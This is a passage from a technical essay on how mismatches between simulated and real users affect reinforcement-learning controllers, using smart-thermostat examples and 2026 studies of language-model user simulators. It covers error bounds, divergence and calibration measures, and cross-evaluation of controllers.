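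In the running example, the loss in return is not proportional to the error in the inferred penalty. Suppose the designer knows the quick occupant's override probabilities but has to infer the penalty for an override, which is really 2 points. Any inferred penalty above 1 leads to the right choice, a 1 °C setback, so an estimate of 1.1, which is 0.9 too low, loses no return. An estimate of 0.9, which is 1.1 too low, makes the controller switch to 2 °C and lose 0.30 points, almost half the available return.

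Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter test. They supposed unlimited data and asked which wrong behavioural models still lead to a reward with exactly the right best policies. They studied the three models that researchers use most:

- The optimality model assumes that people always choose a best action. It tolerates no error at all. Intuitively, it has to read every slip as a preference.
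- The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the action's long-run value. It tolerates a good deal. The person can be random in almost any way, provided that they take the best actions most often and every other action occasionally.
- The causal entropy model assumes that people pursue rewards while keeping their behaviour as random as possible. Its tolerance lies between the other two.

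If the inferred reward also has to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong guess about how random the person is. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions affect the world. For example, if a household gives little thought to next month's bill, an algorithm that assumes more foresight may wrongly infer from the high setpoint that the household loves warmth. The person who sets the dial to 25 °C to speed up the heating has a wrong model of how actions affect the world.

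Skalse and Abate's findings are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. They count a reward as wrong if it changes the best policy even slightly, and they expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies. Both papers support improving behavioural models even if they can't be made perfect, but neither supports trusting an inferred reward in a home whose occupants misunderstand their heating.

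### Slow rooms and repeated adjustments

Many simulated occupants correct the thermostat once and then wait. Real rooms warm slowly, and the repeated overrides in Kane and Sharma's records suggest that people often adjust the thermostat again before the room reaches the temperature they set. A single cold room can therefore lead to three adjustments. Someone comes home to 18 °C and sets the thermostat to 21 °C. Half an hour later the room is at 18.5 °C, so they try 24 °C. The heating carries on past 21 °C while they are cooking, and they turn it down to 19 °C.

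A controller trained with the simpler occupant underestimates the total penalty that follows from provoking the first adjustment. If the quick occupant's first override always leads to two more, each with the same 2-point penalty, the expected return of a 3 °C setback falls from −1.00 to −4.20. The controller may also have learned to resume its plan as soon as the simulated occupant's correction expires, which could start the sequence again in a real home.

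Delay causes a different problem for controllers that keep learning after deployment. In the Indiana house, network faults could stop a command from reaching the thermostat. If the controller still records that command as carried out, it learns from an event that never happened. Mulayim and colleagues recommend discarding records in which the chosen and actual setpoints differ. That is sensible for lost commands, but the setpoints also differ when an occupant overrides the controller. Discarding all of these records would remove the times when someone was cold enough to act, so the controller would learn only from evenings when nobody objected. A designer can avoid this by logging overrides separately, with the occupant's setpoint as the one that took effect.

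Designers sometimes use a model of people to predict responses that have not arrived yet. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) does this for a controller that sets prices and receives the outcomes of orders only after a delay. A model of customer choice predicts those outcomes, while Q-learning estimates the value of each price. The predictions help when real customers differ from the model only in its parameters, for instance when overall demand is higher, but they make the controller worse when customers break the model's assumptions, for example when they fall into groups with different tastes.

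The same distinction between wrong constants and the wrong form applies to heating. If a logistic curve that predicts thermostat overrides uses constants from the wrong city, a few weeks of local data could correct it. But if the curve ignores how long someone has been cold, no choice of constants will make it predict the person who overrides the thermostat after two hours at 19 °C.

### Controllers that expect a particular partner

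A controller can also fail because it has adapted its cooperation to one partner's habits. In the best-known early demonstration, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained controllers for five kitchen layouts in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve. Both get the same points for every soup.

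In a two-player cooking game, some controllers trained by playing with copies of themselves (self-play), and others trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. The self-play controllers scored very well with their own copies but much worse with people or with a human model kept out of training. The controllers trained with the imitation model did better with people than the self-play controllers did, even though the model was only a rough imitation.

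Two copies of one controller can settle on arbitrary conventions, such as always going clockwise around a counter. The convention is efficient as long as both follow it. A person who goes the other way blocks the corridor, and the controller may have no useful response because its copy never did that.

Carroll and colleagues contrast this with competitive games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a controller that plays optimally against a perfect opponent does at least as well against a weak one, since the opponent's mistakes can only help it. Cooperative games lack this guarantee, so a controller that relies on a brilliant partner may score worse with an average person than a cautious controller would. Heating is closer to the cooperative case, because the occupant is not trying to beat the thermostat. A plan that depends on the occupant closing the bedroom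 door at ten fails when they forget.

The human model in Overcooked stayed fixed while the controller trained, but people also change their habits in response to a controller. *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (Suman, Etemad and Rivest, 2021) simulates this for a home that sets temperature and humidity. The simulated person is itself a reinforcement learner. It divides time between rest, leisure such as watching television, and workouts, and it can adjust the temperature and humidity for comfort. The simulation measures comfort with Fanger's predicted mean vote.

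The researchers first trained the simulated person alone, then used Q-learning to train the smart home with that person. The home's inputs were the temperature, the humidity and the person's current activity, and it lost one point whenever the person changed a setting. Finally, the researchers ran the two together. Although the penalty favored leaving the person with nothing to adjust, the person took longer to set the temperature and humidity than before and switched activities more often.

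When two simulated people shared the home, some pairs behaved normally, but pairs whose comfort ranges overlapped less and whose rewards had different structures showed the same odd habits. Testing the smart home with only one of the well-matched pairs would have missed the problem.

The simulation's fixed dew point of 4 °C may explain part of this change, because it ties temperature and humidity together. By the model's formula, warming the room from 20 to 24 °C lowers the relative humidity from 35% to 27%, and setting the humidity back to 35% returns the room to 20 °C. Someone who wants 24 °C at 35% can't have both and may keep adjusting the settings. The same physics applied before the smart home was introduced, so it cannot explain the whole change, but it could have made a small disturbance worse. The experiment shows that two learning systems can disrupt each other, but it had no real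 residents, so it does not show how often this happens in homes.

### How much a small error can cost

If the simulated user behaves almost like the real one in every situation, a standard argument limits how far the controller's real return can differ from its simulated return. The total variation distance ε measures how closely the two users match, and is the largest difference between their probabilities of the same event. For a decision with two outcomes, such as whether to override, ε is the difference between the two users' probabilities of overriding. At 3 °C, the patient and quick occupants differ by 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

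Take a fixed controller, and let V(x) be its expected return from situation x with the real person and V̂(x) its return with the simulated one. Rewards lie between 0 and R and do not depend directly on what the person does. The first reward is then the same in both cases:

V(x) = r(x) + γ E[V(x′)]

V̂(x) = r(x) + γ Ê[V̂(x′)]

E averages over the next situations x′ that the real person brings about, and Ê over those that the simulated person brings about. Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract γ Ê[V(x′)]:

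V(x) − V̂(x) = γ (E[V(x′)] − Ê[V(x′)]) + γ Ê[V(x′) − V̂(x′)]

The first part on the right averages the same quantity, V, in two ways. The building responds identically to identical actions, so the probabilities of the next situations differ by at most ε. V lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), the return from earning R at every step for ever. The first part is therefore at most γεR/(1 − γ). Now let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any situation. The second part is at most γD, which gives

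D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γD

and therefore

D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because one unexpected action can reduce all later rewards and the person can act unexpectedly at every step.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, while the largest possible return is 100. A simulated user that is accurate to within one percentage point in every situation therefore guarantees almost nothing about the real return. The bound on regret is twice as large, because the simulated return may be too high for the chosen controller and too low for the best one. If the reward depends on the person's action, as when overrides carry a penalty, the bound becomes εR/(1 − γ)², which is 100 here.

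A shorter horizon improves the guarantee considerably. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10. But at fifteen-minute steps, such a controller weights an override four hours away less than a fifth as much as an immediate one, so it may choose setbacks that annoy people later in the evening.

Even these numbers depend on two strong assumptions. The error must be at most ε in every situation the controller can reach, including the cold rooms missing from the records. The person's behaviour must also depend only on what the situation x includes, so the argument does not apply if someone's patience depends on last week's cold evenings and x covers only today. An ε of 0.01 is very hard to verify, because estimating an override probability near 0.2 to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,000 observations of a single situation.

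Actual losses are usually smaller than the bound, since it allows every unexpected action to do the greatest possible damage for ever. How much damage an error does depends mainly on how long its effects last. Suppose a controller earns 1 point per step as long as the occupant leaves it alone. The simulated occupant always does, while the real one interferes with a probability of 1% at each step. With γ = 0.99, the simulated return is 100 in all three cases below:

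| What the real occupant does | Real return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts the controller for one step | 99 | 1 |
| Overrides it for four hours (16 steps) | 87 | 13 |
| Switches it off for good | 50 | 50 |

The model's error is 0.01 in every row. A designer who cannot make the model more accurate can still make its errors less harmful, for example by letting users easily suspend the controller for an evening so that nobody feels the need to disconnect it.

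Temperature feedback also corrects many errors in the building model, as it did in the Columbia test house. Some changes in what occupants require may be as easy to handle. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a test by Brandi and colleagues, who trained a controller in a simulated office building and then tried it in four scenarios with different weather, occupancy patterns and temperature requirements. The controller saved 5% to 12% of the heating energy and improved temperature control, whether it stayed fixed or kept learning. Because the weather varied along with the occupants, the spread in savings is weak evidence about the effect of occupants alone. A changed timetable or setpoint is also an easier test than a change in patience, because a controller can receive the new setpoint as an input.

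*On the Impact of Simulated Occupancy Behavior Assumptions on Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Controls* (Mulayim and Bergés, 2025) examines how the simulated occupant affects heating and cooling controllers. Mulayim and colleagues later cited that paper when they warned that model predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning can both struggle in situations their training did not cover. The warning includes controllers with an explicit physical model, such as the one they tested in Indiana. That controller adapted to its house within one or two days, but the test covered a single home with one set of residents, so it could not show how well the controller would work for another household.

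## Measuring how far simulated users are from real ones

The behavioural gap is model mismatch measured on what users do, without asking whether it harms the controller. A designer can measure it in five steps:

1. Choose behaviours that matter to the controller.
2. Split the data by person, not by time step.
3. Compare whole distributions, not only averages.
4. Measure how much real people differ from each other.
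5. Repeat the comparison with the new controller running.

### Choosing the behaviours

For a thermostat, the behaviours that matter are mainly whether occupants override a setback, how soon, by how much and how often. Choosing which behaviours to compare is harder for language-model assistants, because a simulated customer can talk like a real one and still make different decisions.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and its automated sales agent. Of these, 793 ended in a payment. Chen stopped the recorded conversations at several points and had a language model write the customer's next message from the conversation up to that point. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones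 for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 higher for those who did not. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers. When Chen told the simulator that it could lose interest, the average error fell to a fifth of its earlier size, but the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed.

Even a perfect simulator would show part of that difference, because it cannot predict exactly who will eventually pay. Suppose every household overrides on a quarter of evenings, and the simulator reproduces this exactly. It will seem to override too rarely on evenings when the real household overrode (25% against 100%) and too often on the others (25% against 0%). A designer should therefore group households by something known beforehand, such as last winter's overrides. Chen's simulated users were still too keen on average, since they scored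 too high in both groups.

### Splitting the records by person

Thermostat records usually have one row per household per hour. If a designer picks test rows at random, most households end up in both the training and the test data. A flexible model can then identify a household by its timetable and setpoints and repeat its habits, which gives it a high test score even if it predicts new customers poorly. The test therefore needs households that are not in the training data.

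The number of households also matters more than the number of rows. Suppose half of all households override 5% of setbacks and half override 45%, and the records cover 200 setbacks in each of 50 randomly chosen homes. These 10,000 rows estimate the average override rate only as precisely as about 230 independent observations would. The margin of error is about 5.6 percentage points, although treating the rows as independent gives 0.8. Recording more setbacks in the same homes would barely reduce the actual margin of error.

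### Comparing whole distributions

The average override rate in that population is 25%. A population in which every household overrides 25% of setbacks has the same average, but the two look different once each household has been through ten demand-response events:

| Overrides in ten events | Everyone at 25% | Half at 5%, half at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% of households | 30% |
| One to five | 92% | 57% |
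| Six or more | 2% | 13% |

With only one event per household, no statistical method could tell these populations apart. The designer needs repeated observations of the same people.

A simulator can also be accurate on average but inaccurate for some groups of users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites a study in which the accuracy of simulated retail customers varied with the demographic group and dialect they represented.

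### Four kinds of measure

**Calibration** compares predicted probabilities with what happened. The designer sorts the predictions into bins and calculates the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |predicted rate − observed rate|

Suppose a model predicts that occupants will override 10% of one group of 800 setbacks and 40% of another group of 200, but they actually override 8% and 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056, even though the prediction is off by 20 percentage points for the setbacks most likely to be overridden.

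A model that predicts a 25% chance of an override for every household in the mixed population has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between households. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an override, 0 for none), so lower is better. The score is 0.188 for that model and 0.148 for one that predicts each household's true rate.

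**Divergences** compare two distributions category by category. If P(c) is the share of real people in category c and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over c of P(c) × log(P(c) / Q(c))

The forward KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of real users' behavior and Q is the simulator's, is large when the simulator rarely does something that real people often do. The backward version swaps P and Q, so it is large when the simulator often does something that real people rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

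If the mixed population in the table is real and the uniform one is simulated, the forward divergence is 0.47, the backward divergence is 0.32 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.09, even though the averages are identical. The results depend on the categories. If the only categories were "none" and "one or more", the designer would miss the households that override most events. The formulas also don't account for how similar two categories are, so confusing a 1 °C override with a 2 °C one counts as much as confusing it with a 5 °C one.

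A **classifier** is a program trained to tell real records from simulated ones. If it does no better than chance on people it was not trained on, either the simulator is good, or the classifier is weak or has too little data about each person. With equal numbers of households from the two populations in the table, the best possible classifier would be right 50% of the time after seeing one event per household, and about 71% after ten.

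High accuracy can mislead too, because the classifier may rely on something that doesn't affect the controller. For example, the simulated Quebec occupants act only once an hour, so a classifier could identify them by the timing of their overrides even if every other habit were realistic. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search system averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Changing the instructions altered such averages, but a classifier could still separate real from simulated sessions. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random real session as more realistic than a random simulated one, stayed at 0.85 or above, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

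**Precision and recall** separate two kinds of failure. Precision is the share of simulated behaviours that real users show, and recall is the share of real behaviours that the simulator covers. Suppose real occupants sometimes ignore a setback, override it early, override it late or switch the system off. If simulated occupants ignore setbacks, override them early or override them every hour all night, the simulator has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/4. A simulator that always copies one typical person has perfect precision but poor recall, while one that acts at random may eventually cover every real behaviour. These counts ignore frequency, so one simulated occupant who switches the system off is enough to cover that behaviour.

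### The User-Sim Index

None of these measures reaches its ideal value even when it compares real people with other real people. A designer can find a realistic ceiling by randomly splitting the held-out households in half and comparing the halves as if one were simulated.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants in the United States to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. The participants formed three groups, and each group covered all the tasks. Then 31 language-model simulators did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

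The User-Sim Index is the plain average of six scores out of 100:

- Communication style covers habits such as message length and politeness.
- Information pattern covers how much detail users give and how early.
- Clarification covers questions and expressions of certainty or doubt.
- Error reaction covers emotion, accusations and changes of plan.
- Outcome calibration is 100 × (1 − ECE). Here the ECE compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real users, in five bins of task difficulty.
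- Evaluation is 100 × (1 − the average error in the simulator's ratings of the agent), where human ratings are the standard.

The first four scores use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. For a behaviour with an average of M among simulated users and H among people,

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If simulated occupants override 10% of setbacks and real ones 40%, the score is 100 × 0.20 / 0.50 = 40. Rates of 1% and 4% also score 40, although they differ by three percentage points instead of thirty. The uniform and mixed populations would score a perfect 100, because both average 25%.

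The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for the human groups. Some simulators with lower totals did better on individual components:

| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcomes | Evaluation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
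| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 88.3 | 74.6 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human groups on outcomes, but its index ranked 28th of the 31. A developer who wanted to estimate how often an agent succeeds with customers would be wrong to reject it for its low rank. The ranking depends mainly on how simulated users talk, because the outcome and evaluation scores vary much less between simulators than most of the conversational scores do.

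When GPT-4o simulated users, only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Most general-purpose simulators also overstated the agent's success rate, which was as high as 77.8% with simulators but 63.6% with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like real users on 50 of the tasks by instructing it to vary its tone, reveal information gradually and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

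The error-reaction score counts angry or accusing words anywhere in a conversation, so it can include anger that isn't a reaction to the agent's mistakes. The participants were also playing assigned roles. Unlike Chen's customers, they had no purchase of their own to lose interest in, so the index can't show whether simulated customers give up as readily as real ones.

### Gaps in coding and writing conversations

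In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (May 2026) compared whole distributions of user behavior instead of averages. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each conversation, they gave a simulator the real user's goal and let it talk to an assistant.

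A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how the user made requests, responded to answers, gave background and expressed themselves. It also labelled what each message did, such as asking or confirming. A second model turned each description into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted real and simulated users together into 500 groups. The researchers then compared the shares of real and simulated users in each group.

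To check that the groups were meaningful, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 graduate students 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. This supports the grouping but not the size of the measured gap, which depends heavily on the description step. For GPT-5.4 in the coding conversations, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.054 using the raw text and 0.248 using the descriptions. Mehri and colleagues argue that the raw text looks similar because it shares words and topics, which is plausible since each pair of conversations has the same goal. The ranking of simulators was more stable and changed little with other clustering methods or numbers of groups.

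The gaps between two sets of real users were tiny in comparison:

| Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Of the 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro was closest to real users in coding and UserLM-8b was closest in writing, but UserLM-8b had trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test data. A simple classifier could distinguish real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator and task. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced habits such as rejecting a solution and asking for another, but it failed to reproduce terse commands and added thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom expressed.

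HumanLM-opinion nearly matched the best simulator in coding but ranked last on the User-Sim Index. Both results could be correct, since the tasks and measures differed, but a simulator's good score in one setting is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

The study's KL figures need some care. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions can be at most a quarter of the sum of the forward and backward KL divergences. Gemini 3.1 Pro's KL figures in coding are 0.260 and 0.256, which would limit its Jensen–Shannon divergence to 0.129, about half the reported 0.246. The researchers smoothed the distributions for the KL calculations to avoid dividing by zero when groups were empty, which probably lowered the KL figures. These figures can still help rank simulators.

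Part of the gap may also come from the assistants, since the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model. The comparison between real users cannot show this effect because both sets used ChatGPT.

Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, repeated the coding test and measured recall, the share of groups containing real users that also contained at least one simulated user. GPT-4o's recall was 30% with ordinary instructions and 26% with invented personas suited to coding. With combinations of traits sampled from 600 other real conversations, its recall was 73%, and its Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.636 to 0.366. The same method lowered GPT-5-mini's divergence only from 0.587 to 0.532.

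### What combining simulators gains

Mehri and colleagues also combined pairs of simulators by choosing one at random for each conversation. For coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together had a divergence of 0.226, compared with 0.246 for the better of the two alone. This reduction closes about 9% of the distance to the real-user baseline. For writing, combining the same two simulators reduced the divergence only from 0.466 to 0.459.

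For fixed groups, the divergence of an equal mixture of two simulators is never higher than the average of their separate divergences. The mixture beats the better simulator only if the weaker one supplies behaviour that the better one lacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not do this for Gemma 4 31B, and combining the two raised the divergence in coding from Gemma's 0.297 to 0.346. UserLM-8b behaved less like the other simulators, and pairing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 0.401 in writing, slightly lower than its own 0.411.

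Combining simulators cannot remove the errors they share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so close agreement between them did not mean they were right. Zerhoudi then used real answers from seven countries to estimate the shared error on each question and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five, which cut their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. For heating, a designer could similarly measure a simulator's typical error in some homes and use it to correct predictions for others, but should then test the corrected simulator in a third set of homes.

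### Testing the measures with deliberate faults

A designer can check a measure by deliberately adding faults to a simulator and seeing whether the simulator's score falls. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added ten faults to simulated users who work with agents on apps, designs and other products. The faults included pursuing a different goal, dropping requirements and approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults, and their combined scores were even higher for simulated users who approved broken work.

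The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they designed both the faults and the measures, and a set counted as detecting a fault if any one of its measures fell. Their population measures missed one fault, which made the simulator end conversations too early. The undamaged simulator talked for longer than real users, so cutting it short made the conversations look more realistic.

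Shuffling the simulated occupants between houses would be a useful fault to introduce into a heating simulator. The distribution of override rates across the occupants would stay the same, but a household that hates the cold might move from a draughty house to a well-insulated one. A measure based only on the occupants would not detect the change, so the designer would also need to compare each simulated household with its real counterpart.

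A measure is also no longer an independent test of a simulator once developers have used it to improve that simulator. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that one simulator scored especially well on a measure of naturalness, but its developers had optimized it with the same categories of behaviour that the measure uses. A fair comparison needs at least one measure that the developers did not use in building the simulator.

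### Why old logs are not enough

Even a perfect score on held-out households applies only to the conditions in the records. For example, if the logs contain no setbacks above 1 °C, researchers cannot learn from them how differently the patient and quick occupants respond to a setback of 3 °C.

Replaying the records does not help, because each recorded response followed the old controller's action. An occupant who accepted 20 °C on a particular evening might have overridden 18 °C. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem for software agents, where the old conversation no longer supplies the correct reply once a new agent acts differently. Chen avoided the problem by testing one message at a time from recorded histories, but this covers only histories the old agent produced and misses small errors that build up over a whole conversation.

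Reweighting the logs partly fixes this. It weights each recorded evening by how many times more often the new controller would choose that setback than the old one did. If the old controller chose 3 °C on 1% of evenings and the new one always does, each of those evenings counts 100 times, and only about ten in a thousand evenings are useful. If the old controller never chose 3 °C, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

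The old controller may also have used its largest setbacks only on the coldest evenings, in which case the logs mix the effects of setback and weather. People who tolerate an occasional setback may lose patience with one every evening. Reweighting single evenings cannot reveal this if the old controller never used setbacks that often.

The designer therefore has to repeat the comparison with the new controller running. This means recording the simulator's predictions, then trying the controller in a few held-out homes, with some setbacks chosen at random within safe limits so that their size does not depend on the weather. Large errors should show up quickly. If the simulator predicts that 20% of households will override a 3 °C setback, and 12 of the first 20 do, the prediction is almost certainly too low, because a true rate of 20% would produce a result that high only about once in 10,000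 such trials.

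## Measuring what the difference costs the controller

Two simulators can be equally wrong about a person and do very different amounts of damage. Take two simulators of the quick occupant. Simulator X is wrong only at 3 °C, where it gives an override probability of 0.30 instead of 0.80. Simulator Y is wrong only at 2 °C, where it gives 0.90 instead of 0.40. Each has a single error of 0.50, so their average error is the same, but the expected returns differ:

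| Setback | Real quick occupant | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 °C | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1.60 |
| 3 °C | −1.00 | 1.50 | −1.00 |

A controller trained with X picks a setback of 3 °C, which averages −1.00 with the real person, so its regret is 1.70. A controller trained with Y picks 1 °C, which is the best choice with the real person, so its regret is 0. Yet a designer whose records contain only setbacks of 1 and 2 °C would prefer X, because X fits those records perfectly and Y is badly wrong about half of them.

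A simulator error reduces the controller's performance only if it changes the controller's choice. Overestimating the override probability at 2 °C by any amount leaves the choice at 1 °C. If the estimate is below 0.325, the controller switches to 2 °C and loses 0.30 points. An underestimate of 0.08 is therefore worse here than an overestimate of 0.50. At 3 °C, any estimate above 0.46 leaves the choice unchanged.

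These limits depend on the permitted setbacks. If the electricity supplier requires a setback of at least 2 °C, the controller trained with Y compares −1.60 with −1.00 and picks 3 °C, for a regret of 1.40. A designer who changes the permitted setbacks or the reward has to measure the regret again.

### When a wrong model gives the right decisions

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) formalises this idea by defining two models of a person as equivalent if both lead to the same best policy for the controller, even if the modelled people behave differently. For the choice among three setbacks, simulator Y is equivalent to the quick occupant and simulator X is not.

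Nofshin and colleagues use the example of an app that helps someone keep up exercises for an injured shoulder. The simulated patient moves along a chain of states towards recovery and may quit on the way. At each step the app can do nothing, make the exercise feel less burdensome, or make the patient care more about the future. Both interventions carry a penalty for the app and wear off after one step. The app's best policy always divides the chain into three zones. Far from recovery, the app does nothing, because intervening doesn't work or doesn't help enough to justify the penalty. Closer to recovery it intervenes, and near the end it stops because the patient will carry on unaided. They proved that any patient model for which the best policy has these three zones is equivalent to some version of this chain. This includes some much more complicated models, such as those with several measures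 of progress that all lead to the same goal.

They then broke the simple model's assumptions one at a time in twelve tests on simulated patients, and compared an app that planned with the simple model against the best of five alternatives. With small violations, they report that the simple model won nine of the twelve tests, although it has the better average in ten in their table. With large violations, it has the better average in seven.

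Some wrong assumptions lower the app's score far more than others. When the patient's chance of losing progress fluctuated, the app's average score was −5.05 with small fluctuations and −5.19 with large ones. When the model's measure of the distance to recovery was wrong, the scores were −21.18 and −35.8, and the best alternative scored higher both times. A designer with limited time should therefore start by modeling the patient's progress accurately.

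Scores were also very low when the burden of exercising fluctuated, but even an ideal "oracle" app did badly in that test. A low return may only mean that the person is hard to help. Regret accounts for this by comparing the controller with the best controller for that person, which also gets a low return. All the patients were simulated, and the reported results leave out those whom even the oracle could not bring to recovery.

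### Testing every controller with every user

The regret of 1.70 required the quick occupant's true override probabilities, which a designer does not have. Cross-evaluation gets around this by letting several user models stand in for the unknown person. The designer trains a controller with each model, keeping the building, the reward and the algorithm the same, and then tests every controller with every model. The average returns form a matrix, with one row for each person in the test and one column for each person in training:

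| Tested with | Trained with the patient occupant | Trained with the quick occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Patient occupant | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| Quick occupant | −1.00 | 0.70 |

The diagonal entries are the returns when the training model was right, and the others are the returns when it was wrong. Many papers report only the diagonal, but a controller can score well there by exploiting its simulator's quirks. Subtracting an entry from the highest in its row gives that entry's regret.

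Returns should be compared only within a row, because a controller can earn more with some people than with others. The 0.85 in the patient occupant's row is a poor result for that person, although it is higher than the 0.70 below it on the diagonal, which is the best any controller can do for the quick occupant. If an entry off the diagonal is the highest in its row, either training failed to find the best controller for that person or the difference is due to chance. Each column therefore needs several training runs, and the tests need many evenings. With the quick occupant, a 3 °C setback earns either 3 points or −2, so estimating the average to within 0.1 takes about 1,500 evenings, or several winters in one household.

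An average over users can hide a serious failure. Suppose nine in ten occupants are patient and one is quick. The controller that picks 3 °C has an average return of 1.70 across this population, and the one that picks 1 °C has an average of 0.84. A designer who looks only at these averages will choose 3 °C and leave a tenth of households with a return of −1.00. Also reporting the average for the worst tenth of users reveals the problem, since it is −1.00 for the 3 °C controller and 0.70 for the 1 °C controller.

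Averaging the five lowest scores from 50 households makes the worst tenth look worse than it is, because some of those households will have scored low through bad luck. Even if all 50 were identical, the average of the lowest five would be about 1.7 standard errors too low. A designer can avoid this bias by picking the five worst households on half of the evenings and scoring them on the other half.

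Regret measured in a real household is usually too low, because nobody knows the best possible controller for that household and the designer can only compare against the best one tried there.

### Helping people who are still learning what they want

The matrix in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) covers six simulated people. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests one of four machines, and a robot decides which one to play. The person sees the payout and learns from it, but the robot sees only the suggestions. The situation is similar when someone in a new house uses a learning thermostat while still finding out which setpoint they like.

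Five of the six people learn from experience. The greedy learner usually picks the machine that has paid best so far. The win-stay learner repeats a machine that has just paid and otherwise switches at random. The Thompson learner picks each machine with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. The optimistic learner favours machines that might turn out well, and the Gittins learner follows a near-optimal mathematical rule. The informed person knows the best machine from the start and picks it most of the time.

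Chan and colleagues trained one robot for each person and tested it with all six. The entries show how much total reward the robot added or cost, compared with the person playing alone:

| Actual person | Robot assumes greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | Optimistic | Gittins | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
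| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
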